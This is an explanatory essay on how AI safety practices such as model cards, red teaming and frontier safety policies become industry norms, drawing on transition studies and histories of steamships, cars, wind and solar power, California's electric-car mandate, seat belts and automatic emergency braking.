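# How niche safety practices become industry-wide norms in AI development

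## What it means for a safety practice to become a norm

In AI development, a safety practice is a repeatable step a developer takes to find, reduce or disclose the risks of an AI system. Some have spread across the industry. For example, a company that releases a major model today usually publishes a model card with it, a short structured document that states the model's uses, test results and limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by more than 100 experts, describes this as "common practice".

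Many other practices never spread beyond the people who first proposed or tried them. The same review lists fishbone diagrams, which engineers in other industries use to trace a failure to its causes, among the methods for finding AI risks, but it records only a proposal by researchers to use them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies and finds the same pattern. In the earlier studies, many participants had never used, or even heard of, the tools that researchers showed them.

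Usefulness alone does not explain why model cards spread through the AI industry and fishbone diagrams did not. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an expert statement on what the field should study next, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Developers also need a reason to use them.

A practice becomes a norm when others expect developers to follow it and criticise or penalise those who don't. Diffusion, the spread of a practice from one adopter to others, can go far without producing a norm. If ten companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their models and nobody objects when an eleventh doesn't, the practice has diffused but is not a norm. The penalty for skipping a norm may be as mild as a journalist asking why a model card is missing. The penalty can also be a legal one. The European Union's AI Act and SB 53,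 a Californian law on the most advanced AI, both require developers to share some information about risks.

### Niche, regime and landscape

Transition studies, a field that took shape in the 1990s, explains how societies move from one technological system to another, such as from coal power to wind. Its central model, which researchers still debate, has three levels, which Wesche and Hendriks (2026) describe in the textbook *Understanding Sustainability Transitions*.

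A niche is a protected space where a new practice or technology can develop before it is ready to compete. The word does not mean "obscure". New things tend to start out expensive and clumsy and would fail in an ordinary market, so they need protection, such as a research grant or a few buyers who care enough about the environment to pay more for something that works less well. Inside the niche, people can experiment, learn from failures and find allies.

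The regime is the established set of rules, routines, firms, customers and regulators that keeps an industry working as it does. It is hard to change because companies have invested in the current way of working, habits of thought lead people to overlook alternatives, and existing regulations often favour the firms that grew up under them. A good idea can stall even when nobody opposes it, because everyone is busy meeting deadlines.

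The landscape is the set of conditions outside the niche and the regime that no single actor controls, such as wars, recessions, pandemics, and slow shifts in geopolitics or culture. A new technology typically spreads beyond its niche when it has gained strength of its own and the landscape is putting the regime under strain.

In AI, the niche consists of safety teams inside companies, academic groups and small evaluators. The affiliations listed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, are a fair sample. Besides several universities, they include METR, which measures what AI models can do without human help; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, which builds tools for examining models; and AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing. Groups in the niche are protected mostly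 by who funds their work and who sets the timetable. An academic on a grant, or a safety researcher whose manager leaves the team alone, can spend a year on a test that no customer has asked for.

The regime consists of the frontier developers' release routines, together with their investors, the cloud customers who build products on their models, and the regulators. Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. The regime constrains even everyday work. Deng and colleagues found that people who do responsible-AI work, the industry's broad term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety, often have to fit it into timelines and budgets that model developers or product teams have already set.

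Rivalry with China, security scares and public opinion make up the landscape, and they can help or hinder a safety practice's adoption. A security scare may turn an optional test into a requirement, while rivalry can make the same test look like a delay the country cannot risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that governments may hesitate over safety measures that could slow their own developers, particularly if they believe other countries are not taking comparable steps.

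The scheme fits AI imperfectly. A safety team at a frontier developer belongs to the niche while its employer belongs to the regime, so the boundary runs through the company, and sometimes one person works on both sides of it. A safety practice such as red teaming also succeeds when the regime absorbs it, rather than by replacing AI development the way cars replaced horses.

### The four practices

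Four practices have spread far enough to be worth following from their beginnings.

A model card states what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it falls short. A system card is the longer version for a deployed system.

*Red teaming* means having people or programs probe a system for harmful behaviour before others find it. Unlike a fixed test, red teamers can adapt their attacks to the system. But their results depend on their skills, instructions and access, and a team that finds nothing has not proved the system safe.

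*Staged release* means gradually giving more people access to a model, or releasing stronger versions of it, while watching for harm. The developer must be able to stop or reverse the release, which is impossible with an open-weight model because anyone can download and keep its trained parameters.

A *frontier safety policy* is a company's published statement of which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many of the rules take an if-then form. For example, if a model can give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, the company tightens security, restricts access and monitors use.

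A model card takes some staff time and may cause a little embarrassment, whereas honouring a frontier safety policy can mean giving up a launch. The two practices are therefore unlikely to spread in the same way.

### Three tests of adoption

A company that has "adopted" a safety practice may have done anything from publishing a web page about it to cancelling a product because of it. Three tests make the term more precise: whether the practice exists, whether the company carries it out in full, and whether it changes the company's decisions.

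Consider a hypothetical developer called Ostrel. In its published policy, Ostrel promises that a red team will spend three weeks on every new model, and that it will hold back any model that gives real help with writing malicious software. In April, Ostrel tells its largest customers to expect the next model on 1 June. The red team receives the finished model on 5 May and reports three weeks later that a patient user can get working malware out of it. When the launch committee meets two days after that, nobody disputes the finding. But the committee has a launch date, an advertising campaign and a rival who launched in April, so it logs the problem for a later update and releases the model on 1 June. The model's system card includes a page on red teaming that contains no false statements.

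Ostrel's red team completed its testing, but the testing changed no decisions. Adopting a practice in form while everyday decisions stay the same is called decoupling. An outsider who reads the system card cannot tell Ostrel from a company that would have waited to release its model.

A safety practice can also influence decisions without visibly delaying anything. A red team that finds nothing gives a committee no reason to act, and engineers who know that the red team is coming may fix problems early. To judge the practice, outsiders would need to know what the company would have done with a bad result, and they seldom do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an exception. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that new models had crossed a danger threshold in their own policies, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. That passes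 the decisions test about as clearly as public evidence allows, though the evidence came from the companies themselves.

A practice's existence is by far the easiest thing to establish, and the easiest for a company to arrange. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes frontier safety policies as "a mainstream signal" of responsible risk management. A company sends that signal by publishing a policy, whether or not it later follows it. Companies are less consistent in fully carrying out their commitments. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as AI-made, and worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft.

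Most of what researchers know about what happens inside the companies comes from the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. Documentation, internal policies and fairness testing have all become more common since about 2023, and good documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners said that a lack of time made evaluations superficial, and some feared that their work was turning into a "check-the-box" exercise. Leaders often pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

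The typical study in this literature relies on interviews, and only two of the 161 papers include a controlled experiment. Interviews are good for finding out whether a practice exists and how people feel about it, but much worse for showing that a particular launch would have gone differently without it. Much of the literature also concerns fairness and explainability, and its findings may not apply to tests for dangerous abilities, where the stakes and the teams are different.

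### Why a practice is not a product

More people want wind turbines as they get cheaper, because the owner can sell the electricity. Safety practices mostly lack this kind of incentive. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI, gives reasons for this.

Adopting a safety practice takes money or time. Testing, careful data collection and research into social effects all use staff who could be building the next model, and some precautions make the product worse, as when a maker limits the speed of a self-driving car. The biggest drawback may be delay, if the first company to market wins customers, data and talent that latecomers cannot get. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of being first is uncertain, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Where latecomers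 have the bigger advantage, companies are under less pressure to cut corners. Askell and colleagues present their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic case, in which the first company has the bigger advantage.

Much of the benefit of a safety practice goes to people other than the company and its customers. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the repair protected drivers but also pedestrians who had never paid Volkswagen anything. A company that weighs only its own costs and revenues will do too little of this kind of work. *A research agenda for the Sustainability Transitions Research Network* (Köhler, Geels and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in sustainability, which it calls a public good, meaning that everyone gains from it whether or not they contributed. It concludes that public policy has to play a central part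 because firms and consumers have limited incentives to act by themselves.

Buyers of an AI model may be unable to judge its safety, much as airline passengers cannot judge the safety of the software that flies their plane. A careful developer therefore has trouble charging more for its care. A model card can help buyers a little if readers have some way to check it.

How far does the argument go? Businesses that put an AI model in front of their own customers do have reason to care about its mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one provider sells access to several competing firms, for example travel agencies whose chatbot might give bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. A firm's cost per unit of output is

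*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost from accidents that imperfect safety training causes, *N* is the effective amount of safety training data, and β measures how quickly more data helps. Both sides can add to *N*. The provider's data improve the model for every customer, while a firm's own data help only that firm but suit its task better. The provider invests first and then bargains with each firm over the access fee; after that the firms add their own safety training and compete for customers.

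In Tsoy's model, competition leads firms that use a provider's AI to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because lower accident costs give each firm an edge over its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because its safety work benefits all its customers but it recovers only part of that value through the fees it negotiates. These findings partly qualify the pessimism of Askell and colleagues, since they show that safety work can be profitable when it spares business customers trouble they can see. However, Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of frontier safety policies and fall largely on people outside the transaction.

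Requiring a minimum level of safety raises investment in the model, whether the rule applies to the provider or its customers. Strict rules also cut profits and can slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

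## How steamships, cars, wind turbines and solar panels spread, 1780 to today

The ideas of niche, regime and landscape come from histories of physical technologies. These are easier to trace than the history of a safety practice, because people at the time counted ships, cars and turbines. *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes* (Geels, 2001) illustrated the three-level model with the shift from sail to steam in British shipping between 1780 and 1900.

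### From sail to steam

Steamships were slow to replace sailing ships in Britain. British inventors were testing steamboats in the late 1780s, yet in 1850 steamships made up only 4.7% of the country's registered tonnage. Their share rose to 16.6% in 1869, 31.3% in 1874 and 51% in 1883.

Merchants wanted punctual ocean shipping before steamships could provide it. When they relied on sailing ships, nobody knew when a ship would arrive. An Atlantic crossing took about seven weeks, give or take a month. A London merchant needed at least four months to react to a change in American prices, because letters took two months each way. In 1818 four American traders founded the Black Ball Line, whose sailing ships left port on fixed dates, and customers paid extra for the service.

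The first British experimenters wanted steam tugs to pull sailing ships through canals and around ports. Their trials worked, but contemporaries saw no way to make money from them. Robert Fulton found one in 1807 on the Hudson River, where his *Clermont* carried passengers at about five miles an hour against the current. The Hudson suited a weak engine unusually well because it had poor winds, no towpaths for horses, bad roads along its banks and cheap firewood beside the water. Henry Bell began a similar service on the Clyde in 1812, and steamboats moved from rivers to harbours, estuaries and short sea crossings. In the harbours they towed sailing ships, whose owners therefore had little reason to oppose them.

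Steam power was much harder to use on the ocean. Engines burned so much coal that they left little room for cargo, paddle wheels lost contact with the water in heavy seas, and the weight of the machinery bent wooden hulls. Ordinary freight customers had no reason to pay for such ships, but from 1838 the British government subsidised steamship companies to carry mail on particular routes. Mail was light and urgent, so it suited a fast ship with a small hold, and officials wanted quicker news from the empire. By 1862 the subsidies had supported a worldwide network of British steam lines.

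The steady income gave builders room for trial and error. They replaced paddles with screw propellers, but the vibration shook wooden hulls apart, which pushed builders towards iron. Iron hulls disturbed the compass, and nobody had a proper correction until 1855. Some early iron ships capsized at launch. One fleet's owners kept their ships upright by building a brick wall along the inside of the bottom. Insurance premiums roughly show how confidence grew. Premiums on screw ships fell from 4% to 1.25% during the 1850s, and those on iron ships came down in 1863.

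Shipowners could adopt steam gradually while keeping their sails. The *Savannah*, which in 1819 became the first steamship to cross the Atlantic, was a sailing ship with an engine added. The iron *Great Britain* of 1843 still carried sails. British shipbuilders also adopted iron gradually, first for brackets inside wooden hulls, then for whole frames under wooden planking, and finally for the entire hull. Adding a new technology to an old one lets people learn about the new one while keeping the old one as a backup.

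The *Great Eastern* of 1858 was built about six times larger than other ships of its time, without intermediate sizes first, because it had to carry enough coal to reach Ceylon and Australia and return without refuelling. Engineers admired it, but there weren't enough passengers, cargo or docks for a ship that size, and it never made money.

Emigration finally took steamships out of the subsidised niche. The Irish famine, the revolutions of 1848 and the Californian gold rush helped to send more than two million Europeans to America between 1846 and 1855. Steamship companies had little interest in poor emigrants until 1850, when the *City of Glasgow* made a considerable profit by carrying 400 passengers. The share of European emigrants travelling by steamer rose from 45% in 1863 to 81% in 1866. The model places the famine and the revolutions in the landscape because they originated outside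 the steamship business.

Freight came later, as engines used less coal. Compound engines, which use the same steam twice, cut fuel consumption by as much as 60%. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, shortened the route to Asia, and its weak and changeable winds made it useless to sailing ships. Steam could then compete on longer and longer voyages:

| Approximate date | Trade in which steam became competitive | Distance (miles) |
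|---|---|---|
| 1855 | Northern Europe | 500 |
| 1870 | North Atlantic grain | 3,000 |
| 1875 | New Orleans cotton | 5,000 |
| 1895 | Grain and ore from the American west coast | 13,500 |

Sailing-ship owners responded by building larger iron hulls and installing machinery that cut crews to about 30% of their former size. Better charts of winds and currents cut the voyage from England to Australia from 125 days to 92. Owners also moved into bulk cargoes such as wool and nitrate, where a low price mattered more than speed. These measures kept sail dominant for more than a decade after 1870. Steam depended on investments that no shipbuilder could make alone. Britain spent about £159 million on port facilities between 1850 and 1914, and steamers on the long routes needed a chain of coaling stations around the world.

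Geels draws three mechanisms from this history. In *niche accumulation*, a technology moves from one special use to the next, and each use funds improvements that the next one needs. *Add-on and hybrid designs* combine the new technology with the old before the two separate. *Market growth* lets a newcomer find customers without first taking them from established firms.

Geels finds the same mechanisms in other technologies. Radio went from the laboratory to communication with ships and only later to broadcasting, and gas turbines boosted piston engines in aircraft before they became jet engines. But Geels covers these examples only briefly, and the detailed evidence is a single case, which is a weak test of the model because Geels chose it to illustrate the model. Geels also concedes that innovation worked differently in the nineteenth century, when builders often had to launch a ship to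 find out whether the design worked.

### From horses to cars

Unlike steamships, which changed the ports, cars arrived in cities that were already changing. In Geels's account, the safety bicycle, popular in the early 1890s, got people used to private travel and led to an American campaign for better roads. Electric trams let people move to the suburbs, and suburban residents came to see streets mainly as routes for traffic. City governments, which had bigger plans for the streets, took over managing them from local residents. Horses were also expensive to keep and left manure on the streets.

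Rich and adventurous people first used cars for fun, racing them in the 1890s and touring the countryside in the early 1900s. Commuting and other practical uses became common only after Ford brought out the Model T in 1908. Geels argues that the Model T spread quickly because roads, habits and public policy had already shifted in its favour.

Early car buyers could choose between steam, electricity and petrol. Around 1900 the electric car was a serious contender because it was quiet and clean, and it started without a hand crank. However, its lead batteries were heavy and slow to charge, and there was almost nowhere to charge them outside the cities. This hardly mattered to a doctor making house calls in town, but drivers who raced or toured wanted speed and distance, and with a petrol car they could carry spare fuel in a can. Mass production then made petrol cars cheap, and from 1912 the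 electric starter replaced the crank.

The early uses of a technology influence which of its qualities people work to improve. If delivery firms and town doctors had dominated the first car market, engineers might have put more effort into batteries and charging. It is hard to say how much difference this would have made, because the batteries of the time may have been too poor for any niche market to make electric cars competitive. California's experience in the 1990s partly supports this view.

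### Wind power in Denmark and the United States

After the oil crisis of 1973–74, Denmark and the United States both tried to develop wind power. *Creating Technological Momentum* (Sovacool and Sawin, 2010) reports that the US government spent twenty times as much on wind research as the Danish government between 1975 and 1988. Yet by 1990 Danish manufacturers were supplying 45% of the world's turbine capacity.

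Garud and Karnøe's *Bricolage versus breakthrough* describes the American approach to wind turbines as a search for a breakthrough and the Danish one as bricolage, building something up step by step from whatever is at hand. The American government spent about $486 million on wind research between 1974 and 1992. Three quarters went to contractors working on large turbines and the rest to work on small ones, but neither effort produced a viable machine.

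Nearly half of federal wind research spending in the 1970s went to the Mod Program, which NASA and the Department of Energy ran together. Its engineers aimed for turbines of 3 to 5 megawatts, thirty to fifty times the output of commercial machines at the time, which produced about 100 kilowatts. They expected to sell to electricity companies that were used to building large power stations. Many American designers came from aviation and prized light weight and aerodynamic efficiency, but their blades cracked from fatigue in constantly changing winds.

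American engineers also heard little from the people who ran the turbines. One research director complained that the company's only feedback came from lawsuits. In the early 1980s several manufacturers had two years of orders waiting, so they repaired broken turbines without changing the designs.

Danish builders began with a simple, sturdy turbine design that already worked, which Johannes Juul had developed in the 1950s. Wind-Works' *European Experience* traces all commercial turbines to Juul's approach. In 1972 a carpenter, Christian Riisager, built a back-yard turbine that became the forerunner of dozens more. Designers drew on experience with farm machinery, put reliability before efficiency and made their turbines bigger in small steps.

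Many owners of Danish turbines were farmers, neighbours and members of local cooperatives, who lived close enough to notice when a turbine broke. As late as 2005, individuals and cooperatives owned 88% of Danish wind farms. Many Danes had taken up wind power because they opposed nuclear energy, especially after Sweden began building a reactor 20 kilometres from Copenhagen.

Several arrangements turned this enthusiasm into shared knowledge. In 1978 owners and manufacturers each formed an association to exchange experience. By that year a government-funded test station was also operating, and it published comparisons of the turbines on sale so buyers could see which performed badly. Owners who received tax credits or subsidies had to report their turbines' output each year. The state's contribution to the cost of a new turbine fell from 30% in 1979 to 10% in 1988 and ended in 1989, as the machines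 got cheaper.

California also subsidised wind power, with very different results. A federal tax credit covered 25% of the cost of a wind project and a state credit another 25%, whether or not the turbines ran well. Between 1981 and 1985 developers put more than 95% of the world's new turbines in California, and many built wind farms for the tax credits rather than the electricity. The federal credit ended unexpectedly in 1985 and the state cut its own to 10%. Most manufacturers then left the market. Companies that adopt a safety practice only on paper respond to a similar incentive, because they are rewarded for having the practice and nobody checks whether it works.

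Sovacool and Sawin conclude that governments should support many small efforts from the bottom up. The evidence for this is less clear than it looks, because Danish manufacturers earned much of their money in California's wind boom. In 1985 alone, Europeans shipped more than 2,000 turbines to the United States, most of them Danish, so American taxpayers paid for a good part of Denmark's learning. The Danes were ready because they had a reliable product when the Californian market opened, and they could fall back on customers at home when it collapsed. Denmark also had cooperatives, an anti-nuclear movement and a tradition of making farm machinery, and a comparison of two countries cannot separate the effects of all these.

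### Solar power and the learning curve

Solar cells are a clear case of niche accumulation. In the 1950s they were so expensive that satellites were almost their only serious use. Later customers included the operators of navigation buoys and remote telephone relays, who had no cheap alternative because power lines didn't reach their equipment. Pocket calculators followed, since they needed very little electricity.

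None of these uses was large enough to make solar power cheap. Germany created a much bigger market in 2000 with a law that guaranteed owners of new solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for twenty years, at several times the market rate. Denmark had already used such guaranteed prices, known as feed-in tariffs, to support wind power. Unlike California's tax credits, feed-in tariffs pay owners only for the electricity they deliver. German households paid for the scheme through their electricity bills. The promise of steady demand attracted manufacturers, especially in China, and the factories they built lowered the price of panels worldwide.

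The usual way to describe such a fall is the learning curve:

cost = *C*₀ × (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *C*₀ is the cost of a unit at some starting point, *Q*₀ is the total number of units made by then, and *Q* is the total made by a later date. The exponent *b* measures how steeply the cost falls. Each time total production doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−*b*). If the cost falls by 20% per doubling, then 2^(−*b*) = 0.8, so *b* ≈ 0.32.

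Ten doublings multiply total production by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If cost falls 20% with each doubling, the final cost is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%, of the original. Most long-run estimates of the fall in solar panel costs lie between 20% and 25% per doubling. At 25%, *b* is about 0.42 and less than 6% of the original cost remains after ten doublings.

Small differences in the rate matter a lot to whoever pays for the early years. Suppose a new technology costs five times as much as its established rival. Manufacturers must raise total production about 150-fold before the two cost the same if the rate is 20%, and about 40,000-fold if it is 10%. Few governments would keep up a subsidy long enough for the larger increase.

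Time does not appear in the formula, so a technology that nobody buys stays expensive no matter how many years pass. This is the main argument for subsidizing early customers. But the curve describes a pattern in past data and doesn't prove that production caused all of the fall. Laboratory research and cheaper silicon also lowered the price of solar panels, and lower prices increased sales, so some of the causation ran the other way. A government that treats the curve as a law of nature may expect too much from a subsidy.

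### California's stalled mandate

California tried to create a market for clean cars by mandate. Of the five cases, this one is the closest to a safety practice, because a clean car benefits everyone who breathes the air and the buyer gets only a small part of that benefit.

In 1988 ozone in the Los Angeles region exceeded the legal limit on 176 days, and the state risked losing federal money for transport projects. On 28 September 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator, adopted a programme for cleaner cars and fuels. Part of the programme required vehicles with no exhaust emissions to make up 2% of the cars and light trucks sold in the state by each of its seven largest carmakers from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. Collantes and Sperling (2008), in *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate*, studied the hearing records and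 interviewed about 50 people involved. They found that the requirement, which later became so controversial, seemed at the time like a small provision in a large and complicated package.

Carmakers had alternatives to selling the required number of electric cars. A company could pay $5,000 for each one it failed to sell. One that sold 100,000 covered vehicles a year could therefore have ignored the 2% quota for $10 million, which made sense if it expected to lose more than $5,000 on every electric car. Companies could also buy credits from others that had sold more than their quota. CARB had to review the rules every two years, which let it correct mistakes but also gave opponents a regular chance to ask for a weaker rule.

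Carmakers fought the mandate from the start, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Will California's second zero-emissions car mandate avoid the failures of the first?* (2022). General Motors still began leasing its electric EV1 in 1996, and Honda its EV Plus a year later. Carmakers said batteries were an obstacle, and a panel of battery experts that CARB convened for its 1995 review agreed, according to Vergis and Mehta in *Technology Innovation and Policy*. The panel found that the batteries available by the deadline would not meet drivers' needs at a price they would pay, and that better types were about 15 years away.

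CARB then relaxed its requirements in stages. In 1996 it dropped the near-term quotas, and in return the seven carmakers promised to build and sell some zero-emission cars. In November 1998 it let cars with some exhaust emissions count partly towards the 10% target (Salon, Sperling and Friedman, 1999, *California's Partial ZEV Credits And LEV II Program*).

In 2000, thousands of electric car owners wrote to the California Air Resources Board (CARB) in support of the mandate, and the board voted unanimously to keep it. But its statement on the decision, *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*, lists worries about supply, demand and cost. By 2001 the requirement had shrunk to between 4,450 and 15,450 vehicles starting in 2003, down from the roughly 100,000 that regulators had once expected. The biggest retreat came in 2003, when regulators were facing a lawsuit from the car industry and feared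 that nobody could mass-produce battery cars, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet.

PPIC, a Californian policy institute, argues that regulators tied the mandate's goals too closely to one technology and overestimated how soon it would be ready. When they changed the rules, companies could no longer tell how much demand to expect, which may have slowed innovation. The battery panel's forecast supports the first part of this criticism. It pointed to about 2010, and the Nissan Leaf and Chevrolet Volt reached Californian drivers at the end of that year. The forecast may have come true partly because the weaker rules gave companies less reason to hurry.

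However, the mandate seems to have prompted a lot of research. Vergis and Mehta cite a study which found that the yearly number of American patents on electric vehicles was falling slowly before 1991, then rose by about 20 a year until 1998. Funding for government programmes on electric and hybrid cars grew from $18 million in 1990 to $100 million in 2000. But Japan and France had their own programmes, so not all of this research can be attributed to the mandate.

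Petrol cars, the established technology, also improved, much as sailing ships had. CARB's wider programme set emission limits for petrol cars, and Honda met one after another with its Civic and Accord. Cleaner petrol cars improved California's air and weakened the case for requiring carmakers to sell electric ones.

Much of what brought electric cars back happened outside the mandate. Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991 for video cameras, then spread to phones and laptops, whose buyers would pay a high price for low weight. The first Tesla, in 2008, ran on thousands of small cells similar to those in laptops. Hybrid cars such as the Toyota Prius gave manufacturers practice with electric motors, controllers and brakes that recover energy, while a petrol engine covered the long trips. Electric cars returned the same way steamships had reached the ocean, through niche accumulation and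 hybrid designs.

Tesla, a newcomer with no petrol business to protect, still benefited from the weakened mandate because it earned money by selling credits to carmakers that missed their quotas. Public money helped too. CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) records that California offered rebates of up to $9,000 from 2000 and had more than 80,000 public and shared chargers by 2023.

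Plug-in cars passed 10% of Californian sales only in 2021, 18 years after the date in the original rule. In 2022 CARB adopted a new mandate that would have raised the share to 100% by 2035. Zero-emission cars reached 25% of new sales in 2023. The student newspaper Daily Bruin (2025) reported a share of 29.1% in the third quarter of 2025, although buyers were then hurrying to claim a federal tax credit that expired on 30 September. By then the federal government had withdrawn the permission California needed to enforce its rule, and the new standards had become optional.

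### Conditions the cases share

In four of the five cases, early users valued one strength of the new technology enough to put up with its faults. The British government wanted fast mail, racing drivers wanted speed, and satellite builders had no other lasting source of power. The exception was California's electric car mandate. Regulators could order companies to offer electric cars, but in 1990 few drivers had a use for which a heavy battery and short range were good enough.

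Somebody also had to pay while makers learned to improve each technology. Governments paid for ocean steamers, wind turbines and solar panels, rich enthusiasts paid for the first cars, and buyers of cameras, phones and laptops mostly paid for batteries. The payments worked best when they rewarded performance, as mail contracts and guaranteed electricity prices did. California's wind credits rewarded construction, and many turbines built under them soon broke down.

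Each technology depended on supporting systems that its makers didn't control, such as ports, roads, electricity grids and chargers. This helps explain why a technology could still spread slowly after it worked.

Outside pressure also appears in every case, but it is a more doubtful explanation, because people looking back at a success can nearly always find a war, a famine or an oil crisis that helped it along. California was under strong pressure in 1990 from dirty air, a worried public and the threat of losing federal money, but its push for electric cars still stalled because the batteries weren't ready.

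Two of the cases, steamships and the return of electric cars, support the idea that add-on and hybrid designs help a new technology spread. Wind turbines and solar panels spread without such designs, at least if that means machines that combine old and new technology. The evidence that established firms improve their product when a rival appears comes from ships and, less clearly, from Californian petrol cars.

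Some of the lessons that seem most useful each rest on a single case. Only Denmark combined published comparisons of rival products with subsidies that required owners to report results. California is the only case of a binding quota that regulators repeatedly weakened, so it doesn't show whether a firmer rule would have produced better batteries or just more fines. The idea that early uses decide which design wins is based on the first electric cars, but poor batteries could explain equally well why they lost.

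The selection of cases is a weakness because all five are successes, though one came late. To find out which conditions matter, researchers would also need to study technologies that disappeared despite having early users, generous funding and a helpful crisis.

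## How safety practices spread in cars, aviation and nuclear power, 1959 to today

Safety practices such as seat belts are a closer match for AI safety than steamships or solar panels are, because the companies that adopt them get only part of the benefit. Steamships and solar panels spread because they eventually did a job faster or more cheaply than the alternatives. A seat belt makes a car slightly more expensive and no faster, and most drivers never need it. In cars, aviation and nuclear power, accidents, regulators, insurers and pressure from other companies helped safety practices spread.

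### Seat belts

In the 1950s most car seat belts crossed only the lap, so the upper body still swung forward in a crash. Nils Bohlin, who had designed ejection seats for the aircraft maker Saab, joined Volvo in 1958 and combined a lap strap and a chest strap in one belt that people could fasten with one hand. Volvo started fitting it in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent for free. Bohlin later studied 28,000 Swedish accidents and found no deaths among belted occupants in crashes below about 60 miles per hour.

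The open patent made the belt cheaper to copy but gave rivals no reason to do so. In the United States, Congress gave them one by passing a vehicle safety law in 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. Federal rules required belts in new cars from January 1968, and a combined lap and shoulder belt in the front seats from the 1974 model year, 15 years after Volvo introduced its own.

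Most Americans didn't wear their seat belts. Regulators tried to change this with the 1974 models, many of which had a device that kept the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated the device, and in October 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring it. In the early 1980s, still no more than about 15% of American drivers wore belts.

Laws requiring people to wear seat belts worked better. The Australian state of Victoria passed the first in 1970. When Britain followed in 1983, front-seat belt use jumped from about 40% to about 90%. In 1984 the American government told carmakers it would require airbags or automatic belts unless enough states made people wear ordinary belts, and carmakers promptly began campaigning for state laws. About nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear a belt.

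The law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes a rule from early 2025 that required warnings for unfastened rear seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has since eased the rule at the industry's request.

A safety policy that a company has published but doesn't carry out is like a seat belt that nobody wears. Anyone at the roadside could count how many people wore their belts by looking through car windows, but outsiders can't observe an AI company's launch decisions in the same way.

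### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect a likely collision and applies the brakes if the driver reacts too late. In 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to fit it to their cars in the United States without waiting for a law. NHTSA brokered the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund because they pay for crashes.

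Each company promised to equip at least 95% of its vehicles up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and 95% of those up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. NHTSA reported in its first yearly update that only four of the 20 had made the brakes standard on more than half of their 2017 models. By 2019 Ford had gone from 6% to 65% and Hyundai from 18% to 78%, but General Motors and three others were still below one vehicle in three, according to Consumer Reports' *Four Automakers Meet Automatic Emergency Braking Commitments Ahead of 2022 Target*. Four companies had reached 95% in 2019, 15 in 2022 and all 20 in 2023, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

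Some of this would have happened anyway, since Tesla and Volvo were so far ahead of schedule that the deadline can hardly have mattered to them. It probably did matter to the slower companies, which sped up as it approached. Stellantis went from 43% to more than 95% in a single year, according to Autobody News' *3 More Automakers Fulfill Pledge to Make Autobrake Nearly Universal*. In the final year, General Motors rose from 73% to 98% and Porsche from 70% to 96%. The yearly updates listed every company by name, so a slow company could expect bad publicity.

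The pledge had loopholes. Carmakers reported their own figures and could meet the overall target while leaving out their heaviest pickups and vans. In 2023 General Motors had equipped only 6% of its vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds with automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that Stellantis, the last company to meet the 2026 target, did so by fitting the brakes to all its vehicles in that class.

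The performance standard was also low. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 5 miles per hour in each of two tests, at 12 and 25 miles per hour. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car that slows from 25 to 20 miles per hour still hits with (20/25)² = 64% of its original energy.

Congress ordered a binding standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, set out its terms, which go far beyond those of the pledge:

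| | 2016 pledge | 2024 federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 20 that signed | All that sell light vehicles in the US |
| Share of vehicles | 95% | 100% |
| Required braking | Slow down by 5 to 10 mph in low-speed tests | Avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness |
| Deadline for most vehicles | 2023 | 2029, or 2031 under a proposed change |
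| Cost of failure | Bad publicity | Recalls and fines |

NHTSA estimates that full compliance with its automatic emergency braking rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year. The carmakers' trade association asked the agency to reconsider, got only small changes and went to court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule. In November 2026 the agency proposed extending the deadline by two years in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency makes the change final.

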